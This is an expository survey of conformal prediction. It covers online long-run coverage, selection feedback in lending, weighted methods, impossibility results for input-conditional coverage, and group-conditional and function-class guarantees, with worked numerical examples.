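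Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, showed when guaranteeing a tight long-run average must make individual prediction sets less reliable. They considered algorithms whose average error over T steps is within a constant times T⁻ʳ of the target rate α on every data sequence. When the data are i.i.d. and r is at most 1/2, such an algorithm can match split conformal prediction up to constant factors, and the deviations of its current coverage from the target add up to about √T. For r above 1/2, no such algorithm can keep this total below the order of Tʳ. Adaptive conformal inference with a fixed step size has r = 1, so its current coverage never settles at the target, even on i.i.d. data.

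The dividing line comes from chance variation in the number of misses. A perfect predictor with a 10% miss rate makes 1,000 misses in 10,000 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 30. An algorithm that keeps the count much closer to 1,000 has to enlarge its prediction sets after more misses than expected and shrink them after fewer, even though the data distribution hasn't changed. Gui and colleagues' algorithm runs split conformal prediction and intervenes only when the count is about to leave the permitted range.

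### Stronger promises for data in order

A method can aim for good coverage at each step if it makes an assumption about the data. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, assume that the data points are independent but that their distribution may change at unknown times. Their algorithm checks the scores for drift and updates its calibration set when it detects any. They add up how far its actual coverage is from the target at each step, and prove that no method can improve on this total by more than a logarithmic factor. This holds for both sudden changes and gradual drift if the scores come from a model trained on separate data.

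Suppose 10,000 steps consist of four stable periods of equal length, and someone announces each change. Restarting split conformal prediction after each change would keep the average deviation below about 2.3 points, according to a bound that Gui and colleagues cite for i.i.d. data. Liang and colleagues' algorithm has to find the changes itself. Its guarantee does not cover the courier's storms, because the storms make neighbouring errors dependent.

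In the same adversarial setting, Bastani and colleagues' algorithm controls coverage separately for each combination of a threshold it uses and a group of inputs on a list. The groups may overlap. If a threshold and group occur together n times, coverage on those steps is within about 1/√n of the target, ignoring constants and logarithms. The everything-or-nothing predictor does not meet this guarantee, because its coverage is 100% when it outputs full sets and 0% when it outputs empty ones. But each guarantee is still an average over time, so misses can cluster within a group.

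### When the model decides which answers arrive

All these methods need the true answer after each prediction. Gibbs and Candès left delayed answers as an open problem, and some answers never arrive. For example, a bank that rejects a loan application never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid.

Suppose half of a bank's applicants have steady incomes and half have irregular ones. The bank lends to 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, so nine in ten borrowers have steady incomes. A model predicts how much of the loan each applicant would repay, and its intervals cover 92% of applicants with steady incomes and 72% of those with irregular ones. Coverage is then

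0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.72 = 90% among borrowers, and
0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.72 = 82% among all applicants.

A bank can check from its records how often its prediction intervals contain the actual outcome for borrowers, but if it uses the intervals to decide who gets a loan, it needs that rate for all applicants. Adaptive conformal inference doesn't solve this problem. If the bank updates αₜ, the method's adjustable error level, only when it learns a borrower's repayment outcome, the long-run guarantee applies to borrowers and not to the people it refuses.

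If the decision to lend depends only on recorded inputs, the difference between borrowers and applicants is a covariate shift, and the bank can correct it with likelihood-ratio weights. Each borrower's weight is one divided by their probability of getting the loan, which is 1.11 for those with steady incomes and 10 for those with irregular ones. Weighting restores 90% average coverage over all applicants, but it reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 borrowers to about 360. If the bank refused everyone with an irregular income, it would have no borrowers from that group to reweight.

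### Weights for a model that keeps learning

The problem is harder if the bank retrains its model each month and uses the new version to choose the next borrowers. Its choice of borrowers in March then depends on the repayments it saw in February, so the data points are no longer independent.

Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, showed that weighted conformal prediction still works in principle. Each point's weight is again the probability that it is the new one, given all n + 1 points but not their order. If f is the joint density of the data, the weight of point i is

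(sum of f over all orderings with i last) / (sum of f over all orderings).

These weights give at least 1 − α marginal coverage for any joint distribution with a density.

In general, a deployer can't compute these weights. They would have to know f, and distribution-free methods are meant to avoid requiring that knowledge. They would also have to evaluate f for (n + 1)! orderings, about 5 × 10¹⁹ for 20 calibration points.

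Knowing the selection rule removes most of the difficulty. If the relation between applicants' records and their repayments stays the same, that part of f cancels, as it does under covariate shift. This leaves only the probability that the bank's algorithm chose each applicant, given the data it had at the time. The bank knows these probabilities if its algorithm chooses at random and records the probabilities it uses.

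The sum is still large, because each choice depended on what came before it. For 100 initial cases and five later selections, the exact calculation has about 12 billion terms (101 × 102 × 103 × 104 × 105). Prinster and colleagues therefore keep only the factors from the last d selections. With d = 2, about 11,000 terms remain, but the guarantee is no longer exact.

The approximation worked well in their experiments. In one set, a model repeatedly chose which fluorescent protein to measure next, favouring those it predicted to be best. With a neural network and d = 3 or 4, coverage stayed at or above the target for all ten selections, while methods that ignored the feedback or corrected for only one step fell below it. But some intervals were infinitely wide. The researchers could avoid this by limiting how strongly the model favoured particular proteins, which also constrained its search.

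In a second set, the model chose the examples it was most uncertain about, over 70 steps. The new method kept its coverage, but adaptive conformal inference did not. Its guarantee is too weak over so few steps to prevent this. With a 90% target and γ = 0.005, it permits up to 21 misses beyond the 10% the target allows, enough to lower coverage by 30 percentage points.

### When the selection rule is unknown

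The bank may not know its own rule, for instance when loan officers make the final decision. It has the records of all applicants, including those it refused, so it can still estimate each person's chance of getting a loan. The resulting weights are correct only if the officers relied on nothing outside those records.

Suppose they also interview applicants and lend to the people with irregular incomes who seem most reliable. The intervals cover 72% of the irregular earners who got loans, but would cover only 52% of those refused. Coverage for the whole irregular group is 0.1 × 0.72 + 0.9 × 0.52 = 54%, and coverage for all applicants is 73%. Weights based on the records would put that last figure at 82%, and the bank could not detect the error from its data.

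The bank lends to half of its applicants, and its intervals cover 90% of those, so they cover at least 45% of all applicants and miss at least 5%. Without any assumption about the officers, true coverage could be anywhere from 45% to 95%.

Granting a small share of loans at random, regardless of the model or the officers, would fill the gap, because these borrowers would be a fair sample of all applicants. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar setting, in which an algorithm either returns a prediction set or requests the true answer at each step, but never both. Over T steps, the algorithm requests answers at random with probability T⁻¹ᐟ³ and uses each one to calculate how every candidate threshold would have performed. Expected coverage falls below the chosen level by at most a constant times T⁻¹ᐟ³, even though the algorithm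 receives no feedback on whether the sets it returns contain the true answer.

The guarantee becomes useful only over very long periods. With 100 candidate thresholds, the theorem allows a coverage shortfall of about 53 percentage points over 1,000 applications, 10% of which are used for random queries. Over a million applications, the shortfall is at most 5.3 points and the share of queries is 1%. The actual shortfall can be smaller. The theorem also assumes that the algorithm's choices do not affect later data, so it would not apply if applicants learned which answers get a loan and changed theirs.

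## Why can no method guarantee coverage for every input?

Shift, dependence and feedback all break the exchangeability that the coverage proof assumes. But even when the data are exchangeable, the guarantee is only an average over inputs, while a person relying on a single prediction cares about coverage for that particular input.

In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020) describe a doctor who tells a new patient that, based on their age, family history and symptoms, a drug should lower their blood pressure by 10 to 15 mmHg. If the doctor's intervals have 95% marginal coverage, such statements are right for 95% of patients on average. They could still be wrong for every patient under 25 if that group is small enough for accurate statements about other patients to keep the average at 95%.

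Input-conditional coverage rules this out. Let X be the new input, Y its answer and C(x) the prediction set that the method returns for input x. A method has input-conditional coverage if

P(Y ∈ C(x) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α

for every distribution of the data and almost every x, where "almost every" allows exceptions with a total probability of zero. This probability is still an average over training sets and over the outcomes that patients with the record x might have, but no longer over patients. (In this section, the training data are all the labelled cases a method uses, including any calibration set.)

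### Inputs that repeat

The guarantee is easy to give when there are only a few possible inputs. Suppose the courier firm's only input is which of its four depots a parcel leaves from. The firm can then run split conformal prediction for each depot, setting the threshold from that depot's past deliveries alone. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 1 − α at every depot. For a 90% target, a depot with fewer than nine past deliveries gets an infinite interval, but the others get useful ones.

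This works because each input occurs many times, so we can measure the size of its errors directly from the data. But a medical record with exact measurements probably matches no earlier patient's. The theorems below cover an idealised version of this case, in which every input value has probability zero, as with a weight measured to unlimited precision.

### The impossibility theorem

Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no method can guarantee input-conditional coverage for every distribution and still be useful. Angelopoulos and colleagues state the result for a method whose input-conditional coverage is at least 1 − α for every distribution. If single input values have probability zero under a distribution, the method's prediction set for any input x contains any given answer y with probability at least 1 − α. If the answer can be any real number, the set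 is infinitely long with probability at least 1 − α, so its expected length is infinite.

The conclusion applies to all such distributions, including well-behaved ones. A method that is valid for erratic data has to return uselessly long intervals for smooth data too, because no finite sample can show that the data are smooth everywhere.

The everything-or-nothing predictor described earlier does just as well without using the data, since its coverage is exactly 1 − α at every input.

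### Proof by adding one point

1. Take any distribution P in which single inputs have probability zero, and choose any input x and answer y. For the doctor, x could be one patient's full record and y a fall of 300 mmHg.
2. Define a second distribution P′. With probability 1 − ε it produces a case from P, and with probability ε it produces the point (x, y).
3. Under P′, the input x has probability ε, and its answer is always y. The guarantee holds for every distribution, so it holds for P′. When the method learns from P′ data, C(x) must therefore contain y with probability at least 1 − α.
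4. The n training cases from P′ include the added point with probability at most nε. Otherwise they look exactly like n cases from P. When the method learns from P data, C(x) must therefore contain y with probability at least 1 − α − nε.
5. This is true for every positive ε, however small, so the probability is at least 1 − α.

With n = 1,000 training cases and an ε of one in a million, the slack nε is 0.001. At a 95% target, the patient's interval must therefore include a fall of 300 mmHg with probability at least 94.9%. Collecting more data does not help, because a million training cases and an ε of one in a billion give the same slack.

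To get from single answers to lengths, consider a range of answers of width w. Each answer in it is missing from C(x) with probability at most α, so on average the set misses at most αw of the range. But a set no longer than a must miss at least w − a of it. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the set is no longer than a is at most

αw / (w − a).

For α = 0.05, a = 100 mmHg and w = 10,000 mmHg, this is 5.05%. As w grows, it approaches 5% for any value of a, so the set has infinite length at least 95% of the time.

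The doctor could object that a fall of 300 mmHg is physically impossible. Restricting the method to possible values makes the interval finite, but not useful. If the change in blood pressure must lie between −100 and +100 mmHg, then by the same argument the set must include at least 190 of those 200 mmHg on average.

### Proof by hypothesis testing

Tibshirani and colleagues derive the same result from classical testing theory. A prediction set corresponds to a test that rejects every answer outside the set, so the set is smaller when the test rejects more wrong answers.

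If we pick one of K possible labels uniformly at random for a new input x₀, the chance that the prediction set contains it is the set's expected size divided by K. A method with small sets therefore needs a test that usually rejects random labels or, in statistical terms, has high power against them.

A theorem that Charles Kraft published in 1955, and credited to Lucien Le Cam, limits that power. If a test rejects with probability at most α under every distribution in some class, its power against an alternative distribution is at most α plus the total variation distance from the alternative to the class. (The class here includes mixtures of its members.)

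For input-conditional coverage, the class contains every situation in which the guarantee must hold. In each one, the training data come from some distribution, and the new case has a fixed input and a label from that same distribution. Under the alternative, the training data come from P, but the new case has input x₀ and a random label.

The distance between them is zero. To see this, change P so that the labels at x₀ are uniformly random, and leave it the same at all other inputs. The changed distribution gives a situation that belongs to the class. Its training data have the same distribution as before, because x₀ has probability zero and never occurs in them, and its new case has a random label, exactly as in the alternative. The test's power is therefore at most α, so a random label is in the set with probability at least 1 − α, and

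expected number of labels in C(x₀) ≥ (1 − α)K.

With 1,000 possible labels and a 90% target, the set contains at least 900 labels on average, even if the image is perfectly clear and someone who knew the distribution would need only one label. The same bound applies to a method that faces an arbitrary concept shift without new labels, and the reason is similar. In both settings, the method has no labelled example that has to resemble the new case.

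The testing proof needs no ε because Tibshirani and colleagues require coverage at every x in the region where inputs can fall, not only at almost every x. This guarantee is slightly stronger, so the proof can change the labels at a single input of probability zero. The first proof gives x a small positive probability, so it also works when coverage is required only at almost every x. For real-valued answers, applying the testing argument to longer and longer ranges again gives an infinite expected length.

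Both proofs concern what can be guaranteed, and a particular system may still have close to 90% coverage at every input. Ordinary split conformal prediction achieves this when the model's errors have a similar distribution at every input. But exchangeability alone doesn't imply that the errors are similar everywhere, so it can't guarantee this coverage.

### Asking only for large groups

These proofs use strange distributions in which a single patient's outcome bears no relation to anyone else's. A doctor might accept poor predictions for a few such patients, so long as no large group of patients gets them. Barber and colleagues therefore studied a weaker requirement, coverage of at least 1 − α within every group of inputs with probability at least δ. Setting δ = 1 gives marginal coverage, and requiring the coverage for every δ above zero gives input-conditional coverage.

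There is a simple way to achieve this. Run any method with marginal coverage, but with a miscoverage level of αδ instead of α. In the worst case all the misses fall in one group. If the group has probability at least δ, its miss rate is then at most

αδ / δ = α.

For α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the doctor would need 99.5% marginal coverage to guarantee 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this fix trivial because it doesn't adapt to the input. It only makes the method more cautious everywhere.

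The following table shows how much the fix widens prediction intervals for a 95% target. Widths are relative to an ordinary 95% interval, for normally distributed errors and for double exponential errors, which have heavier tails.

| Smallest protected group | Marginal coverage needed | Width, normal errors | Width, double exponential errors | Fewest calibration points for a finite threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
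| Everyone | 95% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 19 |
| 10% of inputs | 99.5% | 1.43 | 1.77 | 199 |
| 1% of inputs | 99.95% | 1.78 | 2.54 | 1,999 |
| 0.1% of inputs | 99.995% | 2.07 | 3.31 | 19,999 |

A randomised version of the fix uses a number c between 0 and 1. The method computes a set with marginal coverage 1 − cαδ, returns it with probability (1 − α)/(1 − cα), and returns the empty set otherwise. Setting c = 1 gives the simple fix, and c = 0 gives the method that returns either the set of all possible outcomes or the empty set.

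### No method does much better

Barber and colleagues proved that these fixes are close to the best possible. Let L(1 − t) be the shortest average length of any prediction set with marginal coverage 1 − t, built by someone who knows the true distribution. If a method has coverage of at least 1 − α in every group of probability at least δ, for every distribution, then whenever single inputs have probability zero,

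expected length ≥ min over c of [(1 − α)/(1 − cα)] × L(1 − cαδ).

The right-hand side is the length of the best randomised fix if its builder knew the distribution.

Suppose the errors are normal with the same standard deviation for every patient. Someone who knew this could get 95% coverage for every patient with intervals 3.92 standard deviations long. For δ = 0.1, the minimum is at c = 1, so a distribution-free method needs intervals that average at least 5.61 standard deviations. Split conformal prediction with a 99.5% target comes close to this length if its model is accurate and its calibration set is large, so more sophisticated methods could shorten the intervals very little.

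The bound follows from a lemma. If a method has the group guarantee, it also has coverage of at least 1 − α within every set B of input–answer pairs that has probability at least δ. Unlike the groups in the guarantee, B can depend on the answer. For example, B could consist of the tenth of patients whose outcomes were furthest from what their records suggested. Good 95% intervals miss half of those patients, but the lemma requires the method to cover at least 95% of them.

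If a method's sets do not depend on chance, its misses have probability at most δ. If they were more likely than that, B could consist entirely of misses, and coverage within B would be zero, contradicting the lemma. B can therefore be chosen to include every miss and have probability exactly δ. At most a share α of B can be misses, so the overall miss rate is at most αδ and marginal coverage is at least 1 − αδ, as with the simple fix. In general, the sets vary with the training data or with deliberate randomisation, and accounting for this introduces the factor involving c.

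The lemma itself comes from treating a long list of cases as if it were the whole population:

1. Draw a list of M cases from P, with M much larger than n². No two cases on the list have the same input.
2. Draw the n training cases and the new case from this list, with replacement. The chance of drawing any case twice is at most n(n + 1)/(2M), and otherwise the result looks just like n + 1 cases drawn from P. With n = 1,000 and a list of a billion cases, that chance is about 0.05%.
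3. On the list, each input has only one answer. The inputs of the cases in B therefore form an ordinary group of inputs, and a new case belongs to the group exactly when it belongs to B.
4. The guarantee holds for every distribution, including the one that draws from the list, so the method must have coverage of at least 1 − α in this group. Letting M grow gives the same result for P.

The patients with surprising outcomes each had a distinct record, and we can't rule out from the data that something in those records determined the outcomes. A method that has to guarantee coverage for every possible group must therefore guarantee it for these patients, even if their outcomes were due to chance.

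A guarantee that allows a few bad inputs is subject to the same lower bound as one that protects groups. Suppose a method guarantees that at most 0.1% of all inputs have a miss rate above 5%. In any group that makes up at least a tenth of all inputs, at most 1% of the group's inputs can exceed that rate, so the group's overall miss rate is at most 6%. The method therefore meets the group requirement with α = 0.06 and δ = 0.1, and the lower bound applies to it.

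The requirement is so demanding because it includes scattered groups of people who have nothing in common except their outcomes. Barber and colleagues point out that a patient would mainly want good coverage among similar patients. Useful guarantees are possible for a limited family of groups chosen in advance, as discussed in the next section.

### Assumptions that avoid the theorems

The theorems apply to methods that are valid for every distribution, so a method that needs to be valid for only some distributions can do better.

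Tibshirani and colleagues note that the textbook interval for least-squares regression has exact input-conditional coverage if its model is correct, meaning that the answers follow a linear trend with normal noise of constant variance. Given the inputs, the prediction error divided by its estimated standard error has the same t distribution whatever those inputs are, so one cut-off gives the right coverage for all of them. The interval is wider for unusual inputs, to allow for error in the fitted line. With 100 training cases and one input variable, it is about 8% wider at four standard deviations from the average input than at the average.

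This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the distribution P′ in the first proof does not fit the model. A linear trend with normal noise cannot include one isolated patient whose blood pressure always falls by 300 mmHg. But the coverage depends on the model being correct. If the noise for some patients is twice as large as the model assumes, a 95% interval covers only about 67% of their outcomes.

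A weaker assumption is smoothness, which means that the distribution of answers changes only gradually with the input. Patients with similar records then provide evidence about a new patient. Barber and colleagues mention an extensive literature on methods that estimate this distribution from ever smaller neighbourhoods of the input. Their coverage at each input approaches the target as the sample grows, but this asymptotic result does not guarantee a level of coverage for any particular sample size.

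The neighbourhoods are also no longer local when there are many input variables. Suppose each variable is spread evenly over its range, independently of the others. With one variable, an interval that contains 1% of the cases spans 1% of the range. With ten variables, a cube that contains 1% of the cases spans 63% of each variable's range, so many of the patients in it are not very similar to the new patient.

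Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend combining conformal prediction with a model of the data. The deployer picks a score that would give nearly the right coverage at every input if the model were correct. For example, conformalized quantile regression gives intervals with this property when the estimated quantiles are accurate. If the data are exchangeable, average coverage is guaranteed, but coverage at individual inputs still depends on the model.

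### Text, images and other inputs that rarely repeat

Computers store every input with a finite number of digits, so strictly speaking all real inputs are discrete. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, for example, has 256⁷⁸⁴ possible values, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. Input-conditional coverage, which is possible for the four depots, depends on how often exact inputs repeat, so being discrete is not enough to make it possible for images.

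The first proof is easy to adapt. Suppose input x has a small probability p, and change the distribution so that its answer is always y. The training data can reveal the change only if x occurs among them, which has probability at most np. The set for x must therefore contain y with probability at least

1 − α − np.

With 1,000 training cases, a 90% target and an input that occurs once in 100,000 cases, the bound is 89%. A classifier with 1,000 labels would have to include at least 890 of them on average for that input. If the input occurs once in 1,000 cases, np is 1 and the bound is uninformative. The difficulty therefore begins with inputs clearly rarer than one in n.

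*Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general version that also covers mixtures of common and rare inputs. A distribution of inputs is called (ε/n, δ)-indiscrete if every set of inputs with probability at least δ contains a smaller set whose probability is positive but at most ε/n. Under such a distribution, a method with input-conditional coverage for numerical answers must return an infinitely long set with probability at least 1 − α − 2√ε, except on inputs with a total probability below δ.

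Suppose a customer service system predicts how many minutes each request will take to resolve. Stock phrases make up 20% of the messages, and every other message has a probability of at most one in ten million. With 1,000 training cases, ε is 0.0001 and 2√ε is 0.02. At a 90% target, the interval is infinite with probability at least 88% for all messages that are not stock phrases. A guarantee for each individual message is possible only for the stock phrases, which people send repeatedly.

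Photographs are probably like the rare messages. Two pictures of the same object seldom match in every pixel, because light, angle and sensor noise vary. Text is more mixed, since short messages such as "thank you" are common while long documents are nearly always unique.

A deployer can use their own unlabeled data to estimate how often the system will receive an input it has never seen. In a list of n + 1 exchangeable inputs, the last is new exactly when it appears only once on the list. Every input is equally likely to be last, so the probability that the next input is new equals the expected share of inputs that appear once. If 80% of logged messages occur only once, roughly 80% of incoming messages will be ones the system has never seen.

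Near-duplicates do not avoid the bound. Two photographs of the same dog may look identical to a person, but using one as evidence about the other requires the smoothness assumption that similar images have similar answers. This assumption is often reasonable, but the resulting guarantee is no longer distribution-free. A deployer could also group photographs by a coarse description, such as "indoors" or "outdoors". Each description repeats often enough to calibrate on, but the guarantee then holds on average across indoor photographs, not for each one.

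### The connection with covariate shift

A method with at least 90% coverage at every input would, as noted earlier, keep at least 90% overall coverage under any covariate shift.

Conversely, a method that keeps 90% coverage under every covariate shift, without being told what the shift is, must have input-conditional coverage. If its coverage were below 90% on some set of inputs with positive probability, a shift to only those inputs would bring its overall coverage below 90%. The impossibility theorem therefore applies to such a method, and its prediction sets are useless. The result by Yang and colleagues for unknown covariate shift goes further, since it applies even to methods that see unlabelled inputs from deployment.

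The result for large groups also has a counterpart for shifted data. Suppose a deployer wants 95% coverage under every shift that makes no input more than ten times as common as before. Restricting deployment to a group that made up 10% of the calibration distribution makes its members ten times as common, so the method must have 95% coverage in every such group. Meeting this requirement is also sufficient, because the worst permitted shift puts all the weight on the tenth of inputs with the lowest coverage. The bound of Barber and colleagues with δ = 0.1 therefore applies, and the deployer can do little better than use a 99.5% target from the start.

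Correcting for one known shift is much easier than guaranteeing coverage for every input, because the method only has to be right for one mix of inputs. But the correction gets harder as that mix narrows towards a single input. With 1,000 calibration cases, a shift to a group that made up 1% of them leaves about ten relevant cases. A shift to one patient's exact record leaves none, so the weighted method's prediction set includes every possible answer.

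Class-conditional coverage similarly protects against label shift. If a method covers at least 90% of the cases in every class, its overall coverage stays at least 90% however common each class becomes. This guarantee is attainable because the same classes recur in the calibration data, but Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that the prediction sets will be very large unless every class has many examples.

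Even perfect input-conditional coverage would not protect against concept shift, because it would hold only for the relationship between inputs and answers at the time of calibration. If a patient's response to the drug has changed since then, it could fall outside the interval every time.

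## Which guarantees for kinds of input can be had, and at what price?

A useful guarantee for every individual input is impossible without further assumptions, but a deployer can get one for each kind of input named in advance. Dividing inputs into narrower kinds takes more labelled data or produces larger prediction sets.

### A separate threshold for each group

When groups do not overlap, the deployer can calibrate each one separately, as in the example of the courier's four depots. This is called Mondrian conformal prediction, after the painter who divided his canvases into rectangles. In the general version given by Angelopoulos and colleagues, a case's group can depend on its input, its answer or both:

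1. Sort the calibration scores within each group.
2. For a group with m calibration cases, take the ⌈(1 − α)(m + 1)⌉-th smallest score as its threshold.
3. For a new input, try each candidate answer. Include it if its score is no higher than the threshold of the group that the input and this answer would belong to.

If the data are exchangeable, coverage is at least 1 − α within every group. To see why, suppose we know which of the n + 1 positions in the data hold members of group B, and that the new case is one of them. Reordering the cases in those positions changes neither the joint distribution nor which positions hold members of B. The members of B are therefore exchangeable among themselves, so the rank argument applies to their scores alone.

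The earlier system with one threshold covered 95% of group A and 70% of group B. If the errors in both groups are normal and centred on zero, B's have 1.89 times the spread of A's. Separate thresholds bring both groups to 90% coverage, making A's intervals 16% narrower and B's 59% wider. The average width hardly changes, but B's intervals are now 89% wider than A's.

Each group needs its own calibration data. At a 90% target, nine cases are enough for a finite threshold, but it takes about 220 to bring the standard deviation of the group's coverage down to two percentage points. If the deployer labels cases at random, small groups require large samples:

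| Group's share of cases | Sample with nine members on average | Sample with 220 members on average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 | 440 |
| 20% | 45 | 1,100 |
| 5% | 180 | 4,400 |
| 1% | 900 | 22,000 |

Labelling extra cases from the small group is cheaper. The guarantee for that group still holds if the extra cases are a random sample of its members, because the proof relies only on comparisons between members of the group.

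### Many classes with few examples

Grouping cases by their true answer gives class-conditional coverage. Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, consider this a more natural goal for images than input-conditional coverage. A photograph of a dog always has the label "dog", so the answer is not random once the input is known.

On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a single threshold with a 90% target produced prediction sets that contained the right label for 89.8% of photographs overall. The rate was 99.2% for flamingos but only 50.8% for water jugs.

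Separate thresholds would correct this if every class had enough examples. A class with fewer than nine examples gets an infinite threshold, so its label appears in every prediction set. If 300 of 1,000 classes were that rare, every set would contain at least 300 labels.

Classes with slightly more data can still have coverage well below the target in a single system, as with any small calibration set. In a typical system with 1,000 classes and ten calibration examples per class, about 107 classes would have coverage below 80%.

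Ding and colleagues therefore pool classes with similar score distributions. They use part of the calibration data to describe each class by several quantiles of its scores, then group classes with similar quantiles using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. They use the rest of the data to set one threshold per cluster. This guarantees at least 1 − α coverage within each cluster, and within each class if all the classes in a cluster have the same score distribution.

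If the classes' score distributions differ only slightly, a class can lose only a little coverage. A cluster's coverage is an average of its classes' coverage, so no class can fall below that average by more than the largest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between two classes in the cluster. Suppose 20 classes with ten calibration examples each share a threshold, and no two of their score distributions are more than three points apart by this measure. Each class then has at least 87% coverage on average. The standard deviation of the cluster's coverage is 2.1 points, compared with 8.3 for a class calibrated alone.

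In tests on four image datasets with 100 to 1,000 classes, clustering usually did better than a single threshold or a separate one for each class when data were limited. But classes too rare to cluster get the threshold calculated from all the data, which has no guarantee for any particular class.

In some datasets, most classes are rare. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, studied two collections of nature photographs, with 1,081 and 8,142 classes. They found that existing methods produced either small prediction sets that often missed rare species or extremely large sets that covered them. One of their remedies is a score that adjusts the model's probability for each label by how common the label is. It is meant to raise average coverage across classes, with rare and common classes counted equally.

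Their other remedy sets each class's threshold between the common threshold and the class's own. This threshold is never below the lower of the two, so the prediction set can miss the true class only when at least one of the original methods would have missed it. The overall miss rate is therefore at most 2α, so for a 90% target this argument guarantees 80% coverage. The deployer can choose how far to move towards class-conditional coverage, but gets no guarantee for each class.

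### Overlapping groups and the worst threshold

People usually belong to several groups at once. A patient may be a woman, over 65 and from a rural area, and the deployer may want 90% coverage for each of these groups. Barber and colleagues calculate a threshold for every listed group that contains the new input, then use the highest. If the patient's three groups have thresholds of 9, 12 and 15 mmHg, her interval extends 15 mmHg either side of the prediction.

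This method guarantees at least 1 − α coverage in every listed group whose probability is at least δ. Every rural patient gets a threshold at least as high as the rural group's own, so coverage holds for that group, and likewise for the others. The method ignores groups with too few calibration cases, which means fewer than 63 when there are 1,000 cases in total and δ = 0.1. It also raises each group's coverage target by 1/n, where n is the number of calibration cases, to offset the small chance that it wrongly ignores a group of probability δ.

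The drawback is excess coverage. Rural women get the higher rural threshold, so coverage among women as a whole exceeds 90%. With a long list of groups, most inputs belong to at least one group with a high threshold, so nearly everyone's interval becomes wide.

The width depends on how varied the groups are, which Barber and colleagues measure by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the size of the largest set of points for which every subset can be picked out by some group that contains none of the set's other points. Suppose the groups are age ranges. For two patients aged 30 and 50, some range includes neither, either one alone, or both. But with three patients, no range can include the youngest and the oldest without the one in between, so the VC dimension of age ranges is 2.

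If each group in a family consists of all inputs within some distance of a centre, the family's VC dimension is one more than the number of input variables. It is infinite if the family contains every possible group.

Useful sets exist when the VC dimension is well below δn/(log n)². The worst-threshold intervals are then close to those built the same way from each group's true error distribution. With 10,000 calibration cases and δ = 0.1, this expression is about 12. The theorem leaves a constant unspecified, but such a small value suggests that groups based on distance are practical only with a few input variables.

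At the other extreme, some families of groups can divide almost every set of 2n + 2 points in every possible way. A method that protects all the groups in such a family for any exchangeable data faces the same lower bound as one that protects arbitrary groups, so it can do little better than raise the overall target to 1 − αδ. For example, a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If we treat pixel values as continuous and have only 1,000 labelled photographs, protecting every group of the form "all photographs within a certain distance of a given photograph" is as hard as protecting arbitrary groups.

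### Fitting a threshold that varies with the input

*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives a way to protect overlapping groups without using the worst threshold among them. The deployer chooses d functions of the input, and the threshold g(x) is a weighted sum of these functions, with weights fitted to the data.

The fit uses quantile regression. If a score S is above the threshold θ, the loss is (1 − α)(S − θ). If it is below, the loss is α(θ − S). For α = 0.1, a threshold that is one unit too low costs nine times as much as one that is one unit too high, so the constant with the smallest total loss is a 90% quantile of the scores. The method then works as follows:

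1. Pick a candidate answer for the new input x and compute its score S.
2. Fit g to the n calibration scores and S together, minimising the total loss.
3. Include the candidate if S ≤ g(x).

Testing every candidate separately would be slow, but Gibbs and colleagues prove that each new input needs only one cut-off for S, and they give an efficient way to find it. If the only function is a constant, the method is ordinary split conformal prediction.

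The theorem applies to every function f that is a weighted sum of the chosen functions and is never negative. If the mix of inputs changes so that each input's frequency is multiplied by a factor proportional to f, coverage after the change is at least 1 − α.

The proof uses the fact that g minimises the loss. Adding a small multiple of f to g cannot reduce the loss further, so its slope in that direction is zero. If no score lies exactly on the fitted threshold, this means

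Σᵢ f(xᵢ) × [1{Sᵢ ≤ g(xᵢ)} − (1 − α)] = 0,

where the sum runs over all n + 1 cases. Weighted by f, a share of exactly 1 − α of them is covered. The fit treats the new case like the others, so by exchangeability its expected term equals the average of all the terms, which is zero. In practice, g passes exactly through a few scores. Counting these as covered puts coverage slightly above the target, and a randomised version of the method removes the excess.

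Groups are a special case. If f is 1 inside a group and 0 outside, the changed mix contains only members of that group, so the theorem gives group-conditional coverage. When the groups do not overlap, the method reduces to a separate threshold for each group.

Covariate shifts are another special case, where f is the likelihood ratio. Ordinary likelihood-ratio weighting corrects for one shift, which the deployer must know or estimate. Here the deployer needs to know only that the ratio belongs to the class. For example, with one function for group A and one for group B, coverage stays at 90% for every mix of the two groups.

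The function-class method can require much less data. Ten yes-or-no attributes divide people into 1,024 combinations, so 1,000 calibration cases provide less than one per combination on average. The method can instead fit 11 numbers, one constant and one coefficient for each attribute. It then guarantees at least 90% coverage for people with each attribute and for people without it, but not for combinations of attributes.

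When scores are continuous, coverage in a group of probability p exceeds the target by at most d/((n + 1)p), where d is the number of functions and n is the number of calibration cases. For 11 functions, 1,000 calibration cases and a group that makes up a fifth of the population, this bound is 5.5 percentage points. With 10,000 cases, it is about half a point. If d is greater than n, the fitted function can pass through every score, and the method returns every possible answer.

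For richer classes, such as functions that can form a bump around any input, Gibbs and colleagues add a penalty on complicated thresholds. With this penalty, exact coverage is no longer possible for every reweighting, but the deployer can use the fitted function to estimate the shortfall for a given reweighting.

### Multivalid methods

Multivalid methods, such as the online algorithm by Bastani and colleagues described earlier, are designed to achieve coverage within each combination of group and threshold.

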